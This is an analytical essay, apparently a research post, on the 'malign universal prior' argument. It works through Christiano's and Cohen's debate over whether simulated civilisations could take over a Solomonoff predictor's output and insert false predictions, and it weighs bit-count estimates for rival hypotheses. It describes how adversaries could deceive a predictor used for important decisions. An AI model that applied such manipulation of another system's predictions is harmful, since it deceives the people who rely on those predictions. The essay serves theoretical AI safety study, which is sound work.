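Cohen concludes from this that looking special to the inhabitants doesn't make a place in the universe good material for output. Even if they knew the place, Cohen argues, they couldn't tell which of its states produced a 0 and which a 1, since both conventions are equally likely. Cohen also concludes that an intelligent civilisation has no advantage over a stupid one, since neither has any evidence to reason from.

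He supports this with a theorem from information theory. Suppose output rule r has probability $p_r$, and the inhabitants bet on it with probability $q_r$. Averaged over the possible rules, the logarithm of their chance of betting on the actual one satisfies

$$\sum_r p_r\log_2 q_r\;\le\;\sum_r p_r\log_2 p_r=-H$$

where H is the entropy of the unknown rule, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The best they can do is to make their bets match the true probabilities, and they then lose H bits on average.

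In Cohen's example, the machine has 10 states and reads three tapes (one input tape and two work tapes), with a 0 or a 1 under each head. That makes 10 × 2³ = 80 situations. In each, the output instruction is equally likely to be "write 0 and move", "write 1 and move" or "do nothing". There are $3^{80}$ possible sets of output instructions, so

$$H=80\log_2 3\approx 127\ \text{bits}$$

The inhabitants might discover that state 7 organises most of what happens in their world, but they would be wrong to infer anything from this about whether the machine writes anything in state 7. In Cohen's view, inhabitants who build a beacon repeat the mistake on a larger scale, because they assume that a feature with a special role in the physics also has a special role in the output.

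Cohen also doubts that sensible agents would act on a guess. In Christiano's accounting, simulators can pick a possible rule at random and act as though it were correct, with the improbability of a correct guess counted in bits. Cohen imagines a choice between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1. A sensible agent wouldn't flip a coin and, on heads, take the gamble fully confident of winning. More generally, an agent that assigns a 1% probability to some world doesn't have a 1% chance of acting as if that world were certain. A civilisation that devoted resources to one arbitrary channel would need an unfounded belief that happened to be true, and the program might have to supply that belief.

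If the inhabitants assume that somebody keeps simulating them because the predictions have been good, they can infer that their output already resembles some data stream in the simulating world. Cohen thinks the natural response is to change nothing. Most inhabitants would regard deliberately outputting a false bit as suicide, since the simulation would end when the prediction failed. If he wanted to influence the simulators himself, he would try to make his world turn out the way he wanted them to believe worlds turn out, for instance by showing that virtue is rewarded and that nuclear waste is cheap to store, though he calls this a long shot.

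He adds that a simple region is where they should least expect the output to come from. If the machine has a large weight given the data so far, it is among the simplest machines that print those data. If the data came from a simple region, a much simpler machine could print them and would have the large weight instead. So the output probably records complicated features of the world, and changing those would take a lot of resources.

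This last step confuses describing a place with describing what happens there. One cell can be easy to specify even when a civilisation uses it to output a long camera recording. A much simpler machine without the civilisation might be able to specify the same cell, but it couldn't output the recording. Cohen's conclusion holds for regions whose contents the laws of physics produce in some simple way, which isn't true of a cell the simulators control.

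### What ignorance of the rule does and doesn't rule out

Christiano claims that the simulators know enough about the probabilities of different rules to choose well. They learn this from their own physics and from studying other civilisations' machines. He doesn't claim that they can observe their output, and in the story he wrote in reply, they "never get any feedback about whether any of this works".

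Christiano also rejects the idea that a wrong prediction would end the simulators' world. Their universe can contribute to the universal prior without anyone running it, because a predictor can reason about the prior without running all its programs. In that case, the simulators are deciding how to behave in somebody's reasoning, and they lose only the influence they use to output a false bit. Christiano concedes that this raises a different doubt, which neither he nor Cohen pursued, about whether such a loose connection gives the simulators any reason to act. If few civilisations think it does, the participation entry grows.

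Cohen's 127 bits measure uncertainty over a particular collection of output rules, and Christiano's main reply is that none of them reads a camera. Finding a sensor and decoding its data takes many more machine states than writing a bit in one of 80 basic situations. The comparison should therefore cover every way of adding output machinery to a given physics. Most additions produce meaningless output. A tiny fraction read something the simulators could control, and a tiny fraction read the camera. The simulators' rule can be extremely improbable and still be far more probable than the bridge rule.

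Once the possible rules differ in length, the entropy bound no longer measures the simulators' prospects, because it limits how well they can bet on average over all rules, while their influence depends on the weight of the rules they write for. Suppose, in another invented example, that one controllable rule has probability 1/1,000 and the remaining probability is spread evenly over $2^{200}$ rules, one of which reads the camera. The entropy is about 200 bits, and the theorem still holds. But simulators who write only for the controllable rule get a weight of 1/1,000. Specifying that rule takes about 10 bits, compared with about 200 for the camera's rule. The simulators are wrong about the output in 999 programs out of 1,000, and those programs drop out when their predictions fail.

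Christiano made the same point in general terms. The inhabitants can ignore every rule they can't control and write for many of the controllable ones at once. The argument fails only if the camera's rule is more probable than the best channels a civilisation can control.

This also answers most of the worry about acting on a guess. Declining Cohen's gamble brings a certain reward of 0.9, whereas a civilisation that wants influence over the prior gets none by declining to send a message. It can send one using few resources, without believing that any particular rule is correct. Some civilisations would decline because they could use those resources for something else, but that doesn't make the senders irrational.

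Because of the symmetry between 0 and 1, the simulators lose only one bit, which the intended hypothesis loses too. Christiano agreed with Cohen that the inhabitants couldn't raise the overall proportion of 1s in the prior, but the inhabitants aim to make a 1 follow one particular long string.

Cohen's set-up still needs some of the 127 bits, because a useful channel has to stay silent until the simulators are ready. If ordinary physics uses all 80 situations, only one of the $3^{80}$ sets of instructions stays silent, and it never prints anything. If ordinary physics instead uses 70 and an extreme experiment can produce the other 10, silence in the 70 takes 111 bits. The simulators then need two of the unused situations, one that writes a 0 and one that writes a 1, which takes about 3 more bits. They can avoid the remaining 8, which therefore add no bits, so the total is 114.

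That is a lot for simulators who were supposed to need a few tens of bits in all. Most of it comes from a prior in which two-thirds of all output instructions write something. On a machine where a program prints only when it contains a command to print, staying silent takes no extra bits. A machine that runs our physics in Cohen's set-up would also have to stay silent until somebody built the camera, and it would need more bits to do so if its table of laws were larger. Some of the extra bits therefore cancel when the two machines are compared, and the remaining difference may favour the simulators.

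### Cohen's concessions and the camera's advantages

Cohen accepted that some output rules need fewer additional states than others. He also withdrew the claim that the inhabitants know nothing about the output, since they can expect it to be fairly simple relative to their world. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, the output is therefore a little more likely to contain it. He still thought this gave them very limited and imprecise control, however intelligent they were.

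The concession is larger than it sounds. A random 1,000-bit string has probability $2^{-1000}$, so if writing it down raises that to $2^{-50}$, control is still poor in absolute terms but has improved by a factor of $2^{950}$. Later in the discussion, Cohen was willing to put the description length of a well-guessed controllable channel at tens of bits, which treats the problem as one of description length and no longer as an impossibility.

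His objection still limits how the simulators' reading rule may be counted. Intelligence doesn't let them choose which rule a program contains, and they can't test by experiment whether they wrote for a good one. The full length of every rule they use counts. If they misjudge which rules are short on the predictor's machine, the longer rules they wrote for are the ones that count, and $W_{sim}$ falls. An estimate that uses the shortest controllable rule and adds nothing for mistakes assumes that nearly all participating civilisations find that rule. If only one in a thousand does, the estimate is 10 bits too low.

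An earlier commenter noted that giving the simulators more computing power usually requires a larger universe, which seems to make the output channel harder to find, and wondered whether there might be a theorem to this effect. A larger universe does make an arbitrary location harder to find, but not a landmark such as the starting cell. It also doesn't make copies harder to find if they occupy a fixed fraction of the structures on a list, although the simulators then need to keep building as their universe grows.

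Christiano grants the camera two advantages, an earlier date and a less crowded world, and the same distinction helps to judge them. If the simulators' universe holds a trillion times as many interesting structures, a rule that selects one by an arbitrary index needs 40 more bits to find a single beacon, which is a real disadvantage for simulators who build only one. Christiano's test is whether the simulators devote a larger share of their universe to the message than ours devotes to cameras, and do so for a larger share of its history. If both are true, the camera's earlier date and less crowded world give it little advantage under rules that sample by share.

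They still help with rules that contain the word "first". A program that scans history and stops at the first suitable object will usually find something from an early, uncluttered period, and nothing the simulators do later can change what it finds. The simulators need a rule whose target doesn't exist until they build it. The number of bits this takes depends on what nature and earlier inhabitants have already produced, and neither side estimated it.

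During the exchange, Christiano at one point called the advantage huge and nearly certain, and at another called it a tentative conclusion that new considerations might overturn. The more cautious version fits the evidence better, since nobody has written down a working controllable rule or a bridge rule. Christiano also offered a test that others could attempt. He challenged Cohen to describe a plausible rule for reading the camera such that Christiano couldn't find a simpler rule for reading something a sophisticated civilisation controls. Cohen didn't produce one, but he proposed a different competitor, a program that finds data important to somebody's decisions and prints them without any simulators.

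## Matching our data: the cost of the target, and programs that search for it directly

Simulators who control a channel can't influence our predictor until they write our camera's data to that channel, and they have no particular reason to choose our camera. A channel can carry only one stream of data, and their models of other universes contain a great many people who rely on the universal prior, each with a different stream.

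### One stream among N

If the simulators choose evenly among N streams, a fraction 1/N of their weight goes to ours. Matching our data then adds

$$T=\log_2 N$$

bits to the simulator hypothesis. The charge is the same whether one civilisation draws a stream at random or a million civilisations in different universes each pick a favourite. If the choice is uneven and our stream gets a share t, the charge is $\log_2(1/t)$.

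Christiano thinks N is small because simulators would bother only with predictions that affect something they want. In 2018 he supposed that one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing. Ignoring the others saves $\log_2 10^{15}$, or about 50 bits, but picking one of the strings that remain still takes bits. For instance, picking one sensor from a list of all those in the observable universe takes about 82 bits. If one in a quadrillion feeds an important prediction, about 3 billion are left, and picking one of those takes 32 bits.

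*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* splits the saving into two parts. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves 10 bits. He also guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, which saves another 20 to 30. This narrowing is known as the "anthropic update". It is easy to count the saving twice by limiting N to the important streams and then subtracting the same 30 to 40 bits from $\log_2 N$.

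Simulators can't avoid the bits needed to specify our camera by shortening their list further. Cohen considers a civilisation that imitates so few streams that picking one takes 7 fewer bits than he would expect. There is then about a 99% chance that our camera isn't on its list. If many civilisations do this with different lists, about 1% of them include our camera, and specifying one that does takes back the 7 bits saved.

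Christiano also has a general argument that the charge is as low as it can be. Let q(x) be the share of stream x among all the streams that people use for important decisions. Suppose the simulators imitate each stream in proportion to q, and some rival predictor gives stream x the probability m(x). Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\log_2 q(x)\;\ge\;\sum_x q(x)\log_2 m(x)$$

so no rival can do better on average over the streams that matter. Cohen used the same inequality to limit how well simulators can guess their output rule, but here it works in their favour. If four streams have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, simulators who match those shares pay 1.75 bits on average, while those who choose evenly pay 2.

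The guarantee holds for the average stream, and ours may be far from average. It also leaves out the rest of the simulators' program. Cohen adds that the guarantee applies only to civilisations that control their world's entire output.

### Paying for the camera a second time

Cohen doubted that picking out our data would take the simulators only a few bits. Simulators who write a mixture of streams affect our predictor only through the part that reproduces our camera's data. He thought they must therefore specify the camera, as the intended hypothesis does, using the same number of bits minus those saved by ignoring unimportant data. Christiano found it awkward to think of a small number as the difference between two enormous ones. His simulators search a model of our world for predictors that matter and copy their input, a process that has little to do with the code a program needs to read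 a hard drive.

The two views are compatible, as we can see by writing out the choice as a procedure. Suppose the simulators draw a universe at random, with simpler universes more likely, and check whether anybody in it relies on the universal prior for something important. If nobody does, they draw again. Let $U=K(P)+K(I\mid P)$ be the length of our laws and starting state, and let a be the chance that a draw passes the check. Our universe may come up on the first draw, or after one failure, or after two, and so on. The total chance that the simulators settle on it is

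$$\sum_{k\ge 0}(1-a)^k\,2^{-U}=\frac{2^{-U}}{a}$$

Drawing again after each failure therefore saves $\log_2(1/a)$ bits. If our universe contains n important streams and the simulators pick one of them evenly, the whole charge is

$$T=U+\log_2 n-\log_2(1/a)$$

In this formula, $\log_2 n$ replaces the bridge rule, which supports Christiano, but the formula also includes our laws and starting state, which supports Cohen.

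This changes the comparison between the two sets of laws. Hutter's rough guess for ours was 16,000 bits, whereas Xu's figures for the Game of Life and its starting pattern come to about 100, and the simulators seemed to gain the difference. But if they favour simple universes when they choose their targets, every extra bit in our laws also makes them less likely to choose us. U then appears in both totals and cancels, which leaves

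$$L_{int}-L_{sim}=K(B\mid P,I)+\log_2(1/a)-\log_2 n-S$$

Here S is the rest of the simulator hypothesis, which consists of the simulators' own laws and starting state, their reading rule and their participation. Any advantage the simulators have must come from the length of the bridge rule and from the rarity of universes with important predictors.

If some universe as simple as the simulators' own also contains a predictor that passes the check, then a can't be smaller than that universe's weight, so $\log_2(1/a)$ can at most make up for the length of the simulators' laws and starting state.

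The simulators don't have to favour simple universes. Christiano expects them to consider how much they value influencing each civilisation, and how much weight its version of the prior gives to their own universe. By that standard, our world might get a much larger or much smaller share than $2^{-U}/a$. Cohen granted, for the sake of argument, that the simulators know the right weights.

He also considered simulators who concentrate on worlds like their own. They are more likely to choose us if their world resembles ours. But the program then has to specify that they live in a world like ours, and he argued that this takes as many bits as it saves.

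### Is a megabyte used up?

Xu looks at the same choice from the predictor's side. When someone uses the prior for an important decision, the observations already show that they are using it, that the decision matters, and which universal machine defines the program lengths. He explains that this combination is rare because many programs don't simulate universes, many universes have no observers, and some observers never invent the prior. Among those who do, few decisions are important, fewer still also use the prior, and even fewer use the version defined by this machine.

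He estimates the total at a megabyte or more of "raw information". He concludes that only programs of at least a million bytes remain, and that nearly all of that length can be used to describe simulators who care about this particular decision.

A megabyte is a reasonable guess for the size of the raw data but not for their description length. For a megabyte (8 million bits) of footage from a noiseless camera, the intended program needs about 16,000 bits for the laws on Hutter's guess, up to about 1,000 for the bridge rule on the long total, and a starting state. Without the starting state, that is about 2 kilobytes. Encoding a real camera's noise could bring the program close to a megabyte, but the noise cancels in the comparison.

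The rarity of the situation doesn't amount to a megabyte either. If each of the six conditions in Xu's explanation held in only one case in a billion, together they would account for about 180 bits, or 23 bytes. For the total to reach a megabyte, each would have to hold in only one case in $2^{1{,}300{,}000}$. Xu guesses the odds for two of them, one in a thousand for importance and between one in a million and one in a billion for the machine, which together come to 30 to 40 bits.

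The simulators therefore don't have a million spare bytes. Every extra property of their universe lengthens their program, which has to stay nearly as short as its shortest rival, however much data the predictor has collected. The six conditions are more useful for estimating how much the simulators save by ignoring unimportant data. On these figures, the saving is tens of bits, perhaps a few hundred.

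### A search with no simulators in it

In 2016 Christiano thought the simulators would have little competition. If their part of the prior takes only a few tens of bits to specify, any competitor has to be at least that short and must also concentrate on important data. Cohen answered that a program could concentrate on important data by itself, because the method was simple enough for Christiano to describe, so somebody could also write it directly into a program.

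Such a direct search program could use the same procedure as the simulators. It draws a universe at random, runs it and looks for somebody who uses the universal prior to make an important decision. If it finds nobody, it draws again. Otherwise it picks one of these predictors and prints the data that predictor receives. The program needs a time limit for each universe, because a universe without predictors might run forever. A very short program can specify an enormous limit, so this adds few bits.

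Let D be the length of these instructions. Under the same weights, the direct search program pays the same target charge as the simulators, so its total length is

$$L_{dir}=D+T$$

It is shorter than the simulator hypothesis if D is less than S. It is shorter than the intended hypothesis if

$$D<K(B\mid P,I)+\log_2(1/a)-\log_2 n$$

If the bridge rule takes the short total of 152 bits, $\log_2 n$ takes 32 bits and a saves nothing, D would have to be less than 120 bits. The direct search program could therefore be shorter than both of the others. If it were, simulators would pose little risk to the predictor, because this program prints only what the camera really records.

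Christiano had already suggested that the shortest form of the intended hypothesis is probably a search for important strings. He doubted that it could compete, because the program has to define "important" in very few bits. The simulators can recognise important decisions without a definition in the program.

He also objected that the program has to describe the universal prior. He argued that even a short interpreter for a simple language is much longer than the simplest universes written in that language. Cohen replied that the simulators face the same overhead, because they can live only in universes that support general computation. He expected universes where simple computations organise themselves to be at least as common as universes where life does.

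This reply seems weak. A universe full of spontaneous computation runs the right search only by accident, whereas simulators write the search program because they want its results. Their interpreter also adds nothing to the length of the program that runs their universe. But the length of an interpreter depends heavily on the machine. If a language has a command like Python's "exec", running an arbitrary program takes only a few extra characters. Christiano had also pointed out that the program can avoid spelling out the prior by looking for predictors and referring to whichever prior they use.

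### Cohen's estimates

Cohen eventually gave numbers for both routes. The first five entries are the steps that a deceptive simulator hypothesis needs, and the last is the direct search program.

| Step | Point estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess well about a channel they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
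| They decide to write the important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to give a false prediction at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| All five steps | 96 | |
| Direct search program | 30 | 18–100 |

Both routes also need bits for the target, which Cohen left out because they cancel. He didn't know how many bits it takes to get beyond very basic outputs, such as an endless row of 0s, but that number belongs in both the first and last entries, so it cancels too.

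On these estimates, the direct search program is 66 bits shorter. He later lowered the third entry to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60, after Christiano suggested that the reading rule could search for a channel. This lowers the simulators' total to 81 bits and the difference to 51. A 51-bit difference still means odds of about 2 quadrillion to 1 against the simulators, but those odds don't measure confidence in the estimates.

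Each of Cohen's ranges is a 50% interval for what his own point estimate would be after he had thought about it alone for an hour and written up his reasoning. The ranges therefore show how stable he expected his estimates to be, not how far the true lengths might be from them.

Cohen also called the ranges fairly correlated, so if one estimate is too low, others probably are as well. Adding the low ends in the table gives 47 bits for the simulators and 18 for direct search, while adding the high ends gives 277 and 100. The direct search program therefore remains shorter if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. The order is reversed only if he underestimated the bits needed for direct search and overestimated those needed for the simulators.

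His 30 bits for the search do look too low, since they cover only six operations at 5 bits each. The short total for the bridge rule included 14 operations just to define one kind of sensor and decode its data. The search program has to generate universes, recognise a predictor in unfamiliar physics, judge the importance of its decisions and extract its input. But 18 bits for intelligent life is low too, since the table of a Turing machine with three states and two symbols takes about 22. For both figures to be right, the machine in question would have to make both tasks unusually short to describe.

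The second and third entries partly overlap, because a full description of any rule that the simulators can use already includes a late start time. Cohen would have allowed only 1 to 5 bits for the existence of a controllable channel, under some definitions of "controllable". Most of the 40 bits account for the requirement that the inhabitants' guess match how that channel works.

The last two steps come to 20 bits, so only one civilisation in a million tries to influence predictions in this way. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible, and thought the figure depended on how many resources the attempt would take. Cohen explained the 5 bits for a false prediction by supposing that 31 of every 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would do so only to keep their simulation running.

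### Scanning for signals instead

Christiano thought the comparison was unfair because Cohen's search program is allowed to scan any number of universes, while the simulators' program has to specify one universe and a channel in it. The simulators' program could also scan universes, looking for patterns that a civilisation can build to influence the prior. One short program would then replace the first three entries. It would also make most of the fourth unnecessary, because civilisations that don't take part wouldn't build such a pattern.

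Christiano thought it extremely likely that this program would be shorter than Cohen's. Cohen's program searches for important data directly, so it needs a test for data that matter to somebody's decisions. This program can use whichever test is shortest to write, such as finding the most frequent sequence or the highest-energy experiments, and the simulators can build something to pass it. Christiano found it hard to imagine a search for important data that wasn't obviously more complex than some search for a thing a sophisticated civilisation could make.

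Cohen agreed that scanning would save many bits compared with his first three entries. But he thought the two scans were very similar, especially since important worlds are probably the ones with intelligent life. A program that scans for signals must also turn a physical structure into a string of bits and, if it finds several signals, combine them or decide which takes precedence. He tentatively guessed that the lengths of the two scans differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

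He also warned that we can't tell which scan is shorter by asking which finds fewer things, because searching for a narrower class doesn't necessarily take more bits. Prime numbers are a subset of the numbers with fewer than six factors, but "find the primes" is probably the shorter instruction.

The further work doesn't clearly favour the direct search. That program will also find many predictors and have to choose one. It must then work out which signals in unfamiliar hardware are the predictor's input, and nobody designed that hardware to be easy to decode. The simulators can make their signal easy to read, provided nature and other civilisations don't produce something else that passes the same test.

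A 15-bit difference in length between the signal scan and Cohen's 30-bit direct search is enough to change the result. If the scan is 15 bits shorter, it takes 15 bits, and adding the full 20 bits for behaviour brings the simulators' total to 35, which is 5 more than the direct search. But if the test also selects the civilisations that take part, only the 5 bits for a false prediction are added, and the simulators' total is 20, which is 10 fewer than the direct search. If the scan is 15 bits longer, the simulators need 20 to 35 bits more than the direct search.

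### Is importance itself simple?

A direct search program is short only if it can define importance briefly. Christiano, Vlad Mikulik and the early critic discussed this in 2018. Mikulik had written a post restating Christiano's argument, and the critic had argued that deceivers need long descriptions.

Mikulik argued that simulators who search every universe could narrow their options to the few strings used for pivotal decisions, and that picking one of those would then take very few bits. The critic thought this depended on strings that are much more useful to predict than their complexity would suggest. He doubted that any exist, because a description of the circumstances that make a string so useful to predict should also give a short way of computing it, with no agents involved.

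Mikulik agreed that some programs would support the true string. But he thought that those programs, and others supporting false continuations, would supply most of the probability, so we could no longer learn much from the prior about the process that produced the data. This would be less worrying if the largest contribution came from an honest search, because such a search gets its data by running our universe.

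Christiano asked the critic how many bits it would take to specify that people's predictions about a string, made with the universal prior, are very important. He conceded that this might take fewer bits than the alternative, but thought it relatively unlikely. The alternative is to specify an arbitrary quantity that living things can control in a rich universe, then add the bits for the fraction of such quantities that simulators choose to use.

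The critic then made a different argument, that important strings must come from simple processes, because a process that takes many bits to specify rarely occurs, and predicting something rare is less useful. He didn't think importance itself was a simple property, or that it would help to narrow down the string.

That is reasonable for data that many people need, such as the positions of the planets, but Christiano rejected it for the camera. He argued that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other places on Earth, but no simpler. The critic said he now saw the point.

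Christiano's answer shows that unimportant data can be just as simple as important data, so a preference for simplicity won't pick out the important streams by itself. But it doesn't show that a definition of importance has to be long, and nobody in the exchange tried to write one. By the rule for addresses, a definition that narrows a list to one entry in a quadrillion is worth including if it takes fewer than 50 bits.

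### The simulators' physics against a pointer to our planet

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reaches nearly the same comparison as the formula for $L_{int}-L_{sim}$. In Wyeth's version, the simulators in Adversaria simulate Predictoria, so their hypothesis has to pick out a simulation with Predictoria's laws. Those laws count on both sides and cancel, which leaves the length of Adversaria's own laws to be compared with the length of a pointer to one planet and one predictor on it.

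Wyeth assigns no bits to most of the pointer in the simulator hypothesis, because the simulators look only for decision-makers. Under the universal prior, however, the data need not come from a decision-maker. They could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. An inhabited planet may be somewhat simpler to specify than an arbitrary one, but the intended hypothesis still needs bits to specify that the sensor belongs to a robot or is attached to a brain.

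He blames this on how the universal prior treats the predictor. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but the prior doesn't favour hypotheses in which the data reach a computer or a living thing. Wyeth compares the malign-prior argument to the reasoning of someone who thinks it unlikely that he would be a conscious being rather than a rock, and concludes that a conscious creator must have wanted him to exist.

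If the prior already included the assumption that its data came from a working predictor, the intended hypothesis would need fewer bits for its pointer. The direct search program adds this assumption explicitly, which takes D bits.

Wyeth's claim that Adversaria's physics makes intelligence short to describe also leads back to the direct search, because the intended hypothesis could borrow that physics. Its bridge rule could contain Adversaria's laws and starting state, use them to obtain a test for intelligence, and apply the test to our universe. Roughly,

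$$K(B\mid P,I)\;\lesssim\;K(P')+K(I'\mid P')+c+\log_2 n+d$$

where c is the length of the code that turns Adversaria into a test for important predictors, and d is the length of the decoder for the camera's data. The longer c and d are, the more room the simulators have for an advantage. Wyeth thinks c is small and concludes that Adversaria doesn't have a drastic advantage over the alternatives.

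It is less obvious that c is small than Wyeth suggests. If intelligent beings fill a universe, a short program can point to one of them. Using that example to recognise intelligence made of different matter is harder, and the program would have to contain the solution. The simulators solve this problem themselves, without lengthening the program that runs their universe. Cohen's direct search program needs much the same test for intelligence, so if c is hundreds of bits, his estimate of 30 is much too low.

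## Adding up the bits, and what changes the result

A test for important predictors might take 30 bits or several hundred, and the ranking of the three programs depends on which it is. Most of the other lengths are nearly as uncertain, so no single total is very reliable. It is more useful to compare three totals with different biases. The first below favours the simulators, the second favours the intended hypothesis, and the third favours direct search.

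Suppose that the simulators and the search program both draw universes at random, with simpler ones more likely. Then all three programs need U bits to specify our laws and starting state, and the tables leave U out. The intended hypothesis also needs bits for its bridge rule. Both rivals need $\log_2 n$ bits to choose our stream among n important ones, but they need $\log_2(1/a)$ fewer bits because they skip universes without an important predictor.

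In the last column, "published" means someone has proposed the number, though it may still be a guess. "Calculated" means the number follows by arithmetic from rough quantities given earlier, and "assumed" means it is a guess needed to complete the total.

### A total that favours the simulators

| Entry | Intended | Simulators | Direct search | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's address | 244 | | | Calculated |
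| Definitions and decoder | 750 | | | Assumed |
| Simulators' laws | | 32 | | Published |
| Their starting state | | 64 | | Published |
| Their reading rule | | 16 | | Published |
| Participation | | 7 | | Published |
| Search instructions | | | 750 | Assumed |
| Choosing our stream | | 32 | 32 | Calculated |
| Skipping other universes | | −96 | −96 | Assumed |
| Total beyond U | 994 | 55 | 686 | |
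| Odds in favour of the simulators | $10^{283}$ to 1 | | $10^{190}$ to 1 | |

The figures for the laws, starting state and reading rule come from *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and the 7 bits for participation come from Christiano's example of a 1% chance. The search program gets 75 operations at 10 bits each, the same as the definitions and decoder in the bridge rule, because it also has to recognise a device and decode its data. The saving equals the bits for the simulators' laws and starting state combined, which is the most it can be if some universe as simple as theirs contains an important predictor.

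This total assumes a language that favors the simulators. At 10 bits per operation, the total allows only about three operations for their laws. The language must therefore have the Game of Life almost built in, even though defining a camera and reading it still takes 75 operations.

### A total that favours the intended hypothesis

| Entry | Intended | Simulators | Direct search | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
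| Camera's address | 82 | | | Calculated |
| Definitions and decoder | 70 | | | Assumed |
| Simulators' laws | | 256 | | Published |
| Their starting state | | 40 | | Assumed |
| Their reading rule | | 30 | | Assumed |
| Participation | | 20 | | Published |
| Search instructions | | | 150 | Assumed |
| Choosing our stream | | 32 | 32 | Calculated |
| Skipping other universes | | −18 | −18 | Assumed |
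| Total beyond U | 152 | 360 | 164 | |
| Odds in favour of the intended hypothesis | | $4\times10^{62}$ to 1 | 4,096 to 1 | |

Here the language suits our physics, and the Game of Life takes 32 bytes, one of the other lengths on Xu's list. The simulators start from a random board. The participation entry, based on Cohen's estimates, is that about one in a million civilisations take part. The search program gets 30 operations at 5 bits each, roughly twice as many operations as the bridge rule needs to define and decode one kind of sensor.

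The saving of 18 bits is the doubtful entry. It is based on Cohen's figure for the emergence of intelligent life and the assumption that every inhabited universe contains an important predictor. But the simulators' universe accounts for 296 bits of this total, so universes with predictors would have about $2^{278}$ times as much weight as universes with simulators. That is hard to believe, since both kinds of universe need intelligent life and a lot of computing power.

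One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* says the central questions are how many short programs contain would-be simulators and how many contain people who use the prior for decisions. He adds that these might even be the same programs, and asks for at least an attempt to estimate the numbers.

We can put his suggestion into the formula. If universes with simulators and universes with important predictors have the same total weight, then $\log_2(1/a)$ equals the length charged for the simulators' laws and starting state. The two entries cancel, and the simulators' advantage over the intended hypothesis becomes

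$$K(B\mid P,I)-K(R\mid P',I')-\log_2(1/p)-\log_2 n$$

The number of bits the Game of Life takes no longer matters. With the other entries from the second total, the simulators have an advantage of 152 − 30 − 20 − 32 = 70 bits. The same change helps the search program even more, because it gets the saving without needing bits to specify a particular universe.

### A total that favours direct search

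| Entry | Intended | Simulators | Direct search | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's address | 244 | | | Calculated |
| Definitions and decoder | 70 | | | Assumed |
| Simulators' laws | | 32 | | Published |
| Their starting state | | 64 | | Published |
| Their reading rule | | 30 | | Assumed |
| Participation | | 20 | | Published |
| Search instructions | | | 100 | Published |
| Choosing our stream | | 32 | 32 | Calculated |
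| Skipping other universes | | −18 | −18 | Assumed |
| Total beyond U | 314 | 160 | 114 | |
| Odds in favour of direct search | $1.6\times10^{60}$ to 1 | $7\times10^{13}$ to 1 | | |

The search instructions take 100 bits, the top of Cohen's range and more than three times his point estimate. Direct search is still shorter by 46 bits, because the simulators' entries, excluding the two they share with the search program, add up to 146 bits. It remains shorter as long as its instructions take fewer than 146 bits.

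### Changing one entry at a time

The next table changes only one entry in each total. Each cell names the shortest program and how many bits shorter it is than the next shortest.

| Change | First total | Second total | Third total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simulators, 631 | Intended, 12 | Direct search, 46 |
| Camera's address by coordinates alone, 377 bits | Simulators, 631 | Direct search, 196 | Direct search, 46 |
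| Camera's address by a list of sensors, 82 bits | Simulators, 631 | Intended, 12 | Direct search, 38 |
| Arbitrary start time for the simulators, 202 bits more | Simulators, 429 | Intended, 12 | Direct search, 200 |
| Every sensor counts as important, 82 bits to choose ours | Simulators, 631 | Intended, 62 | Direct search, 46 |
| Saving on other universes raised to its limit | Simulators, 631 | Direct search, 196 | Direct search, 46 |
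| Every civilisation takes part | Simulators, 638 | Intended, 12 | Direct search, 26 |
| One civilisation in a trillion takes part | Simulators, 598 | Intended, 12 | Direct search, 66 |
| Simulators' laws at 32 bits | Simulators, 631 | Simulators, 16 | Direct search, 46 |
| Search instructions at 30 bits | Direct search, 89 | Direct search, 108 | Direct search, 116 |
| Search instructions at 750 bits | Simulators, 631 | Intended, 208 | Simulators, 154 |

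The length of the search instructions is the only entry here that can reverse all three results. It is also among the least studied. Cohen's range of 18 to 100 bits is the only published estimate, and nobody has written the search program.

The start time doesn't change which side is ahead in any of the totals, although critics of the argument have worried about it a lot. Even an arbitrary tick on the scale of our universe's age adds only 202 bits. The simulators lead by more than that in the first total and are already behind in the others.

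Varying the share of civilisations that take part from one in a trillion to all of them doesn't reverse any result either. It can do so only when the lead is small. For example, if the Game of Life takes 32 bits in the second total, the simulators lead by 16 bits when one civilisation in a million takes part, and they would fall behind if fewer than about one in 70 billion did.

Xu suggests that rivalry among simulators need not reduce their combined weight. In his example, 100 universes have equal influence and different aims, and each could act with a 1% chance. Each then takes a penalty of about 7 bits, but together they have as much weight as one universe that always acts. He also describes a possible stalemate in which everyone distrusts the prior, nobody uses it for decisions, and simulators have nothing to influence. The stalemate would break down if some universes had ample computing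 power and began using the prior before anyone in them had noticed the danger.

The intended hypothesis wins by only 12 bits in the second total, so the camera's address matters there. Coordinates alone would add 295 bits.

The choice of stream can't change the ranking of the simulators and the search program, because it adds the same number of bits to each. It does affect the intended hypothesis, which stays ahead of direct search in the second total only if our universe contains more than about a million important streams.

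### A penalty for running time

All these totals ignore the time a program takes to run. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a measure of simplicity that takes it into account. In Xu's description, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so a program of L bits that runs for t steps has an effective length of

$$L+\log_2 t$$

Suppose running our universe until the camera has recorded its data takes $10^{120}$ steps. The penalty is then about 399 bits. Both hypotheses run a universe, so only the ratio of their running times affects the odds between them. The simulators' program may take longer, because life has to appear, take over its universe and model other universes before it writes anything. If the program takes a trillion times as long, it loses about 40 bits relative to the intended hypothesis. It would have to take about $10^{283}$ times as long to lose its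 whole lead in the first total.

The speed penalty does remove some of the simulators' other advantages. A start time of $2^{256}$ has a very short description, but reaching it takes at least $2^{256}$ steps, which adds at least 256 bits. On a random board with $2^{100{,}000}$ cells per side, updating every cell once adds 200,000 bits. Under this penalty, simulators need a universe that produces them quickly from a small starting state.

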